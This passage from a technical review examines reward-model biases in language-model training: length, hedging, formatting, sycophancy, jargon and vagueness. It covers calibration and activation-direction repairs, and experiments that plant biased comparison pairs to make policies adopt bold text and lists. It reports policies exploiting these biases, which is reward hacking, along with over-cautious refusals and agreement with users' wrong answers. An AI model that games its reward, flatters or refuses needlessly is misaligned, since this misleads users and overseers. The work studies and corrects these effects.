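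Miao and colleagues attribute this decline to patterns that a length penalty cannot catch, such as excessive caution. Lamparth and colleagues describe the behaviour as over-cautious refusals, which is more specific than the original wording. The original paper illustrates the caution with sample answers but does not compare how common it was with and without the penalty. It also lists caution and redundancy among the patterns that reward models generally favour. The simplest interpretation is that caution was a residual bias that the penalty did not address. It is unknown whether the penalty made the policy more cautious, as substitution would require.

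An indirect comparison shows that the length penalty did improve the policy. Miao and colleagues compared PPO, with and without the penalty, to a policy trained by their own method, which penalises changes in the size of the network's last-layer activations and does not target any property of the text. With Llama3-8B on general instructions, their policy won 68% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 12%, while against PPO with the length penalty it won 58% and lost 16%. The length-penalised policy also did better than ordinary PPO against their policy on the other three test sets.

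They ran a similar comparison with ODIN, the reward model with separate heads for quality and length. A policy trained on ODIN's scores with the activation penalty added beat the policy trained on ODIN alone in 67% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost in 8%. So correcting for length still left room for a large improvement, at least according to GPT-4's judgements, which the experimenters did not adjust for length. The comparison does not identify which behaviours improved.

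If both results do show substitution, the policies moved in nearly opposite directions, towards too much confidence in one experiment and too much caution in the other. The reward models could explain the difference. One penalises hedging, while the other was trained partly on harmlessness comparisons, where cautious replies often win.

### Subtracting the average score for each length

The second test concerns a correction that involves no training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

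r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y)

The calibration method estimates the length bias from a large batch of answers that the reward model has already scored. For each answer, it takes a fixed fraction of the batch, the answers closest to it in length, and fits a straight line through their scores, with more weight on the closest ones. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose scores were far from the line, so that a few unusual answers don't distort it. The line's value at the answer's length is the expected score, and subtracting this from the actual score gives the calibrated score. Statisticians call this method LOWESS, for locally weighted scatterplot smoothing. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

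The method requires that the bias change slowly with length and that the batch contain enough answers of every length. It also requires that, on average, true quality not depend on length. Huang and colleagues recognise that this last assumption can fail, and include a constant that adjusts the correction's strength.

Huang and colleagues first tested their correction on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs of answers in which one is better. Across 33 reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points, and the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A plain penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced the correlation only to 0.209, partly because reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be large for one and negligible for another. The penalty changed almost nothing for Eurus-RM-7b. The correction also works on other features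 a program can count. When applied to the number of headers, lists and bold phrases, it raised average accuracy by 1.86 points.

Another test used scores from eight reward models to compare chat models. The experimenters asked the same chat model for normal, concise and verbose answers and measured how much its win rate varied. With Eurus-RM-7b, this variation fell from 37.8% to 11.8% after calibration.

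They also used the calibrated scores for training. Two policies each wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a pair for DPO. Each cell in the table gives the value before DPO, after DPO on the original scores, and after DPO on the calibrated scores, in that order.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | Average on eight benchmarks |
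|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9 / 41.8 / 51.4 | 1,967 / 2,404 / 1,867 | 62.7 / 60.5 / 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9 / 41.0 / 50.5 | 1,967 / 2,438 / 1,858 | 62.7 / 60.9 / 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0 / 62.8 / 69.5 | 1,521 / 2,365 / 1,798 | 63.7 / 58.9 / 60.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0 / 63.2 / 70.5 | 1,521 / 2,106 / 1,780 | 63.7 / 55.3 / 58.3 |

Calibration raised the win rate by seven to ten points in every case. Win rates with the plain penalty were only one to four points lower, so reducing the reward for length by either method produced much of that gain.

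The benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, are more informative about what remained after calibration. DPO on the original reward scores lowered the average benchmark score in all four cases, and calibration recovered between about a third and two thirds of the loss. The rest could come from other biases in the reward scores, from length bias that the calibration missed, or from the fine-tuning itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that the losses were larger for Gemma because they trained it with a higher learning rate.

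### Correlation across prompts and within them

In their re-test, Lamparth and colleagues used three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a reward model from AllenAI and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each prompt, they applied best-of-N selection to 64 answers from a small language model. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. They fitted the calibration on some prompts and tested it on others, 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

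The calibration worked by the usual measure. Across the pooled answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt. An invented example with two prompts and two answers to each shows why this matters.

| Prompt | Length (words) | Original score | Expected score for this length | Calibrated score |
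|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 300 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 300 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 500 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the original scores, an extra 100 words adds one point within either prompt. Prompt B also has higher scores and longer answers than prompt A, so a straight line through all four answers rises by two points per 100 words, twice the reward for length within a prompt. Subtracting that line leaves a pooled correlation of zero between length and score. Within each prompt, however, the shorter answer now leads by two points, so it is selected instead of the longer one.

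The calibration counts the difference in average score between prompts as part of the length bias, but it should exclude this difference. The zero level of the score is arbitrary for each prompt, so a higher average for prompt B may mean nothing. Best-of-N, GRPO and the optimum of the KL-regularised objective depend only on score differences within a prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect them.

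The opposite error is also possible. If both scores for prompt B were 12 points lower, the line would fall by one point per 100 words. Subtracting that line would then double the reward for length within each prompt, from one point to two per 100 words. This could happen with mathematics problems, where harder questions may need longer solutions and receive lower scores.

The re-test found changes in both directions. The next table shows correlations calculated separately for each prompt's answers and then averaged over prompts. The length-adjusted win rate compares answers selected after calibration with those selected before it, so 50% means no difference.

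| Reward model | Correlation on AlpacaEval, before → after | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Correlation on GSM8K, before → after | Accuracy on GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
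| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five models favoured longer answers, and the correlation was stronger than before for the four newer ones. The calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval, but the length preference that affects selection became slightly stronger on average for both sets of prompts.

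The effect on the quality of the selected answers was mixed and mostly small. On AlpacaEval, two win rates were significantly below 50% and two significantly above it, all within two points. On GSM8K, the only substantial change was a 3.6-point loss with the AllenAI model, or about 29 of the 807 questions. Lamparth and colleagues warn that the length-controlled win rate is sensitive to changes in length, so a shift towards shorter answers might lower it even if the answers are no worse.

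The correlation within prompts also predicts these outcomes poorly. The smallest Skywork model developed the strongest preference for short answers, yet it had the highest win rate. The calibration nearly removed DeBERTa's length preference on GSM8K, but accuracy did not improve. Five reward models are too few to show much more than that the effect of the calibration depends on the model.

These results are compatible with the gains on RewardBench, which also compares answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues found that the most biased reward models gained the most. In the re-test, DeBERTa had the strongest preference for length within prompts, and calibration reduced its preference most reliably. The four newer models had little such preference before calibration. Calibration could reduce their pooled correlation with length, but much of that correlation probably came from differences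 between prompts. The DPO results fit this account, since calibration left Llama's answers shorter than before training and Gemma's longer, although other changes in the answers could have had the same effect.

The re-test used the standard strength of correction for every model. A weaker correction might have avoided some of the reversals on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, where the newer models had almost no length preference before the calibration, no correction may have been best. A more direct remedy would be to subtract each prompt's average score and length before fitting the line. In the invented example, this gives the correct slope of one point per 100 words and removes the length preference exactly.

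Lamparth and colleagues also did not measure confidence, formatting or any other feature of the selected answers. The two significant losses on AlpacaEval could therefore come from overcorrecting length, shifting to another bias, or both.

They ran the same tests on the probe method of Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal features. This method did better, but the comparison needs some caution because Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers. With the probe, the correlation within prompts moved towards zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval, and four of them selected better answers. The fifth, the AllenAI model, had its correlation fall almost to zero (−0.011), but the answers it selected won only 46.2% of comparisons with those it had selected before the correction.

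## What reward models corrected for length still reward

The probe method comes from Fein and colleagues' wider audit of the same five reward models, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They measured how each model's scores respond to length, hedging, agreement with the user, the order of answer options and the writing styles of particular language models, then tried to edit the biases out. DeBERTa, from 2023, had no correction for length. Fein and colleagues describe the data behind the other four as curated to eliminate a preference for longer answers, so the audit can show which biases remain after such a correction.

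That description is too narrow for the three Skywork models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that they pooled 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million. Annotators checked a small share of the labels, using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs following the annotators' examples, and reward models trained on the earlier labels helped filter the rest. These steps were meant to catch wrong labels of any kind. If the resulting models stopped favouring long answers, that may have been a side effect of better data.

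The developers' own tests already showed some sensitivity to style. RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers, has pairs that match in style and harder pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy was lower on the harder pairs, falling from 95.0% to 86.5% for Skywork Llama 8B, from 85.7% to 70.1% for Skywork Qwen 8B, and from 78.0% to 54.8% for Skywork Qwen 0.6B. An earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters had dropped from 74.2% to 49.3%, so the new data helped, at least at that size.

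### Long right answers against short wrong ones

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a solution can be padded without changing its answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) from the attempts. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer (477 words on average). A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether it is given the original correct solution or the longer rewrite.

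| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, verbose | Verbose, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa cannot distinguish correct from incorrect solutions here when their lengths are similar. It does well on the verbose version only because the correct solution is the longer one. The four newer models have the opposite bias, toward short solutions. The AllenAI model scored the wrong solution higher in 19% of cases when the correct one was concise, and in 44% when it was verbose. None of the four scored the short wrong solution higher in most cases, but padding alone lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points.

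Fein and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove the preference for long answers can introduce a bias toward short ones. Their finding does not show that corrected reward models penalize length in general.

On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, the scores of all four newer models correlate positively with length (0.27 to 0.47). These correlations are harder to interpret because they pool answers to different prompts, but three of the four models also gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The reversal is therefore clear only for padded solutions to mathematics problems, where a reader might well prefer the short version too. Fein and colleagues checked the original solutions but do not describe checking the padded ones, so some of those may also contain new mistakes.

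There is little independent evidence. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for examining reward models, reports that a Skywork model gave longer answers lower scores, while another model, ArmoRM, was neutral on length. This check used only three pairs of answers.

### Hedges, users' opinions and the order of options

The next three tests use multiple-choice versions of GSM8K, MMLU, BigBench reasoning tasks, and PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. The table shows the results before any repair. The position column shows the largest standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions on any of the four sets.

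| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Agreement with a user's wrong answer | Effect of option position (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63% | 27.7 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 58% | 10.8 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 31% | 7.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 24% | 9.2 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 43% | 17.2 |

To test the effect of hedging, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They wanted a reward model to rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Instead, hedging the right answer made it lose much more often to a plain wrong one. Average accuracy fell from roughly 66% to 44%, a relative loss of about a third. The results by model show that the 22.6% average loss mentioned earlier is in percentage points.

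On the mathematics questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged right answer almost three quarters of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time.

DeBERTa, the one model without a length correction, has the smallest penalty for hedging. Correcting for length may have created the penalty in the other models, since hedges add words. But DeBERTa's accuracy on these questions is near chance even without hedges, and it also differs from the newer models in architecture, size and training data. Separating these causes would require training two reward models on the same comparisons, one with the length correction and one without. The audit includes no such pair, so its results show which biases remain but not whether a length correction made them worse.

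To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues added a sentence to each question suggesting an answer from the user. They kept only questions on which the reward model ranked the right answer first without the suggestion, so uncertainty is unlikely to explain agreement with a wrong one. The models still agreed with wrong suggestions in 24% to 63% of cases. The newer models agreed with right suggestions in 84% to 99.6% of cases, while DeBERTa agreed about equally often whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

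*reward-lens*, by contrast, reports that its two models strongly penalize sycophantic answers, but it bases this on only two pairs. Neither result shows how much a trained policy would learn to flatter.

Option order matters less for most of the newer models, with some large exceptions. When the options were listed within a sentence, Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last, but the gap was at most 3.1 points on the other three datasets. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models generally favoured the first. A policy cannot rearrange the user's options, so it could exploit this bias only by choosing answers by their position.

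### The style of particular language models

The last test checks whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's output. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts from real users. For each answer, they computed the log-probability per byte under one language model and subtracted the median across nine others. A high value means the text is more typical of that model than of the rest. They repeated this for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and correlated the values with each reward model's scores.

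The correlations are weak on average, with mean absolute values between 0.08 and 0.12. The strongest, 0.37, is between the scores of Skywork Qwen 0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a style that all five reward models favoured. Squaring the correlations suggests that they account for roughly 1% of the variation in score ranks on average, and 14% for the strongest.

Fein and colleagues interpret this as familiar styles contaminating the reward. But answers that resemble those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be better answers. The Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the Llama 2 models, which are older and weaker. Changing the statistic or the set of comparison models did not remove the correlations, but none of these checks held answer quality constant. The case for calling this bias spurious is therefore weaker than for any other bias in the audit.

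### Removing a direction

The repair works on the reward model's internal activations. A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the vector h, and a final layer converts h into a score. To find the direction for a feature, Fein and colleagues collect h for examples with the feature and examples without it, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the difference to length one:

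p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it) / size of the difference

For length, the two groups are the verbose and concise correct solutions. For hedging, they are the same answers with and without the hedge. The product p · h measures how far an answer lies along the direction, and the repair subtracts that part:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along p. If the final layer is linear, so that the score is w · h plus a constant, the repair changes the score by −α(w · p)(p · h). The repair then subtracts a fixed multiple of one feature, much like a length penalty, but the feature is measured from the reward model's own activations.

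Removing several features at once requires one more step, because their directions may overlap. Take an invented vector h = (1, 2, 5), a length direction (1, 0, 0) and a hedging direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The products with h are 1 and 2.2. Subtracting both parts gives

(1, 2, 5) − 1 × (1, 0, 0) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1.32, 0.24, 5)

The repair changed the length component from 1 to −1.32, reversing its sign, because it subtracted the overlap between the two directions twice. The Gram–Schmidt procedure prevents this by first removing the part of the hedging direction that lies along the length direction, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and then rescaling the result to (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the components along the two perpendicular directions then gives (0, 0, 5), which removes both features and leaves the third number unchanged.

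### What the repair fixed

On the mathematics solutions, the repair closed most of the gap between verbose and concise answers for three of the four newer models, and their accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a point. Skywork Llama 8B's 2.1-point improvement on verbose answers was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's fall from 83.7% to 46.6% counts as a success by this test. Without its preference for length, the model had almost no basis for choosing the right solution.

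The hedging results are stronger. The average accuracy penalty for a hedge shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The repair also worked on RewardBench 2, where it changed the preferred answer in 257 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.29 on a ten-point scale of expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the answers they replaced.

The repaired models still sometimes reward hedging when they should not. On questions where they could identify the right answer, they scored its plain version above the hedged one in only 55.5% to 76.5% of cases, depending on the model and question set. A policy trained on these scores could therefore earn more reward by hedging answers that the reward model ranks as correct.

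A related experiment shows more directly that removing a direction can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues labelled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence when it was right. Fully removing the confidence directions from Skywork Qwen 8B raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork Llama 8B, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength left it unchanged. Because these directions carried mostly bias in the Qwen model but useful information in the Llama model, a developer would need labelled answers to choose the removal strength, α, for each model.

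Position bias decreased less consistently. DeBERTa's spread on multiple-choice GSM8K dropped from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork Llama 8B's stayed at about 7.6. In the sentence format, its gap between first and last place fell only from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

### Harmful and helpful agreement

The repair did not eliminate agreement with the user. Following the user's suggestion sometimes improves the score, because the user can be right when the reward model is wrong. The next table gives averages across the four question sets, weighted equally. Harmful agreement means following a wrong suggestion on a question the model otherwise gets right, and helpful agreement means following a right suggestion on a question it otherwise gets wrong.

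| Reward model | Harmful agreement, before → after | Helpful agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |

Helpful agreement fell by more than harmful agreement in every model. In the AllenAI model, helpful agreement fell by 54 points while harmful agreement fell by only 2, and on GSM8K its harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

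Fein and colleagues attribute this to how the reward model represents agreement. They trained a linear classifier to detect each feature from the model's activations, removed the direction the classifier used, and then trained a second one. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For length, the first classifiers scored between 0.84 and 1.00, and the second between 0.51 and 0.77. For distinguishing harmful from helpful agreement, the first classifiers scored only 0.49 to 0.77. If no direction separates the two well, removing one cannot eliminate harmful agreement while preserving helpful agreement.

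Fein and colleagues also class model style as a bias too complex for a linear repair, but the evidence for this is weaker. The first classifiers for style scored 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered their scores to between 0.53 and 0.62, close to guessing. By that measure, style looks about as removable as position. They argue that style is too entangled with content for removing a single direction to work, but they give no scores for a reward model repaired this way.

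### The cost, and the effect on selected answers

Removing all the tractable biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest loss from the length repair alone was 2.2 points, for DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues used a statistical test to check that no loss exceeded five points. That margin is generous, since five points separate the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The absolute scores are hard to compare with other work. Liu and colleagues report 84.1% for Skywork Llama 8B, while the audit starts from 89.4%.

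Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the scores. For Skywork Qwen 8B, removing the length, position and hedging biases reduced the average score difference between better and worse answers from 10.7 to 5.5. Smaller score differences act like a stronger KL penalty, so a policy trained on the corrected scores with the same β would change less, and might exploit the reward model less for that reason alone.

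Best-of-64 selection on GSM8K is the closest the audit comes to measuring true quality under optimisation. The length repair reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length within a question from 0.076 to 0.007, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. They already had almost no length preference among these ordinary answers, so the repair had little to correct and did not remove the causes of their remaining errors.

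Fein and colleagues used a different length direction for AlpacaEval, where the results were better and four of the five models selected preferred answers. They built it from the longest and shortest answers to other AlpacaEval prompts, because the choice of examples matters for open-ended questions. The gains therefore don't show that a direction learned from mathematics improves selection elsewhere.

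Most of the audit uses questions with checkable answers and short, fixed phrasings, and Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired scores. After each repair, they measured only the bias it targeted, so it is unknown whether removing the length direction changes a reward model's preference for confident or agreeable answers. The overlap between directions makes such a change possible. The re-test by Lamparth and colleagues, who include three of the audit's authors, did not measure this either.

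## Lists, bold text and flattery: other features exploited during training

A reward model can have a bias that training does not exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this by adding a preference for one feature to a reward based on a written rubric, and keeping a clean version of the reward for comparison. The features tested were word choice, formatting, tone and self-praise, each on two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the training reward kept climbing while the clean reward fell or levelled off. The other two showed no exploitation. The experimenters suspect that the policy produced the rewarded behaviour too rarely for training to reinforce it, and that longer runs might have changed this.

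Tests on pairs of answers can show that a reward model prefers a feature, but only an optimised policy's answers show whether the policy learned it. Both kinds of evidence exist for formatting and flattery, while the evidence for jargon and vagueness covers only the reward models.

### Which formats evaluators prefer

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first counted formatting in the answers from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones. But the preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, so these counts cannot show whether voters preferred the formatting or the length.

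In the next test, Zhang and colleagues held length nearly fixed. They paired answers that contained a format with copies that had only the format removed, making 200 pairs for each of six formats. An unbiased evaluator should prefer the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it more than 70% of the time for every format, counting ties as half. The table gives the corresponding percentages for three reward models.

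| Reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |

All three models favour bold text, but their preferences differ on most of the other features. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on data meant to counter several known biases, including length but not formatting. After the fine-tuning, the preference for bold weakened, but the preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%, which is too large a change to be due to chance. This shows that correcting a reward model for some biases can leave it with a stronger bias on a feature that nobody was correcting. It does not show that correcting for length strengthened the preference for lists, because the fine-tuning changed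 several things at once.

### From a few hundred pairs to a policy that uses bold text

Zhang and colleagues tested how much data it takes to make a reward model prefer bold text or lists. They took comparisons from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained either feature. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in format, always labelling the formatted answer as preferred, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

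Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred lists in 51% of tests. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%. That is at most about 100 pairs, since the full set had 71,600 before the deletions. For bold text, adding 0.70% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. Zhang and colleagues treat the initial 57.5% as evidence that deleting formatted answers does not fully remove the bias, but with 200 test pairs that figure is barely distinguishable from 50%.

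A reward model learns the preference from unusually few planted pairs, because the two answers in each pair differ only in format and the model can fit them only by rewarding it. Ordinary comparisons differ in many ways at once, so the model presumably learns less about format from each one. Together they can still produce the same preference. A reward model trained on the data with nothing deleted and no pairs planted preferred bold text in 89% of tests and lists in 92.5%.

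The policies learned these preferences to very different degrees. In best-of-N selection from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a reward model with both biases planted, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% for a single sample to 51.9% for the best of 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for a reward model that preferred bold in 83% of test pairs. But the 83% measures how often bold text raises the score, not by how much. If the bonus is small, differences in content will usually determine which of 256 answers scores highest.

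The cleanest comparison comes from DPO. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 59,000 prompts and used four reward models to score them. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and trained a copy of the same starting model on those pairs. All four policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting model. The policy from the reward model trained with planted bold pairs used more bold than the policy from the reward model trained without them. The two reward models differed only in those pairs, so the preference for bold must have caused the difference.

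A third set of runs started from a model that almost never used bold text, and the reward model again had both biases planted. Iterative DPO collects new answers from the current policy between rounds of training. The last two rows describe policies that other developers trained from the same starting model, using reward models with no planted pairs.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
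|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO, nothing planted | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| PPO, nothing planted | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

Methods that keep sampling from the current policy increased bold text much more than a single round of DPO on the same number of prompts. As the policy uses bold more often, more of the new answers contain it, so the reward model can score it highly more often. The planted pairs may account for little of the increase, because the policy with the most bold text was trained without them. Zhang and colleagues did not run online training with their own reward model trained without the planted pairs, which would have shown how much the pairs contributed.

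They also did not control for length in any of the policy runs or report how long the answers were. This matters most for lists. In the DPO experiment, the reward model without planted pairs had almost no preference for lists when the text stayed the same, yet its policy wrote more of them, probably because lists tend to come with something else the reward model favours, such as length or detail. If so, part of the increase in lists was a side effect of exploiting length, and a length correction might have reduced it.

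The policy with 41.5% bold text could be informative here. Zhang and colleagues say that its developers subtract a length penalty from the reward when labelling new answers, but do not say whether this policy was trained that way.

It is unclear whether any of this made the answers worse. Win rates roughly doubled or tripled, but the judge was GPT-4, which is itself biased toward bold text. On the three math and programming benchmarks, only the GSM8K score under PPO fell by more than a point. The experiments show that the policies learned the formats, but if the only harm is that answers look alike, this is at most a mild form of reward hacking.

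Zhang and colleagues also adapted ODIN's two-headed reward model to formatting. ODIN's correlation term becomes unstable for rare features such as bold text, which many training batches don't contain, so they grouped the pairs that contained the format and skipped the term for batches without it. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, and a separate correction reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54%, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench. When they corrected one format alone, they reported the preference for that format only, so their results don't show whether the preference for the other changed.

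### Five features compared with human judgement

Because people may have good reasons to like lists, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with human annotators on the same pairs of responses. It tested five features: length, structure (mostly lists), technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which it defines as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

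Bharadwaj and colleagues made each counterfactual pair by having GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature and then rewrite the result to remove it. They paired the two rewrites and left out the original, so that if a reward model reacts to GPT-4o's rewriting itself, the reaction affects both answers. When testing features other than length, they wanted the two answers in a pair to be about equally long, but their instructions for adding and removing jargon or flattery do not mention length. Some of the measured preference for jargon and flattery could therefore be a preference for length.

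Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For vagueness, the judges were co-authors of the paper, because the questions required expertise. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same comparisons, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence about reward models in general.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the annotators' majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while annotators preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, far more often than annotators preferred it. The gap was smallest for structure, which reward models and annotators favored at about the same rate.

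Similar overall rates of sycophancy can hide disagreement about individual answers. Annotators chose the more agreeable answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the two disagreed on 40.6% of the individual pairs. Language models acting as judges were much worse, choosing the agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, so flattery may raise win rates based on their judgments.

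The training data contained some of these patterns in a weaker form. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models seem to have amplified modest patterns in the data, although the correlations cannot rule out other causes.

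### What the counterexamples changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove each preference by adding counterexamples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and labelled the original preferred answer as better. They fine-tuned a reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes supplemented with ordinary comparisons. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

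| Feature | Change in how often the reward model prefers it | Change in disagreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

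The reward models moved closer to the annotators on both measures for vagueness and jargon, but not measurably for length. A reward model that chooses the longer answer 15.2 percentage points less often, while disagreement falls by only 3.4 points, has corrected about nine verdicts per 100 pairs and introduced about six new errors. Its preference for longer answers has weakened, but it has not become much better at identifying when length is useful.

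The results for structure and sycophancy suggest overcorrection, though the intervals are too wide to be sure. The reward models did not prefer these features more than people did, and the counterexamples taught them that an answer with the feature is always worse. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed after any of the corrections, so they would not have shown which corrections helped.

Correcting length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 counterexamples for each, also worked. The preference for longer answers fell to 45.2%, for jargon to about 23% and for vagueness to 38.5%, while the RewardBench score fell by roughly 0.9%. For each single correction, however, Bharadwaj and colleagues report only the feature they targeted. They also did not optimise a policy against any of these reward models, so we don't know whether a policy trained against the uncorrected models would have learned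 to write jargon or vague generalities.

### Flattery before and after training

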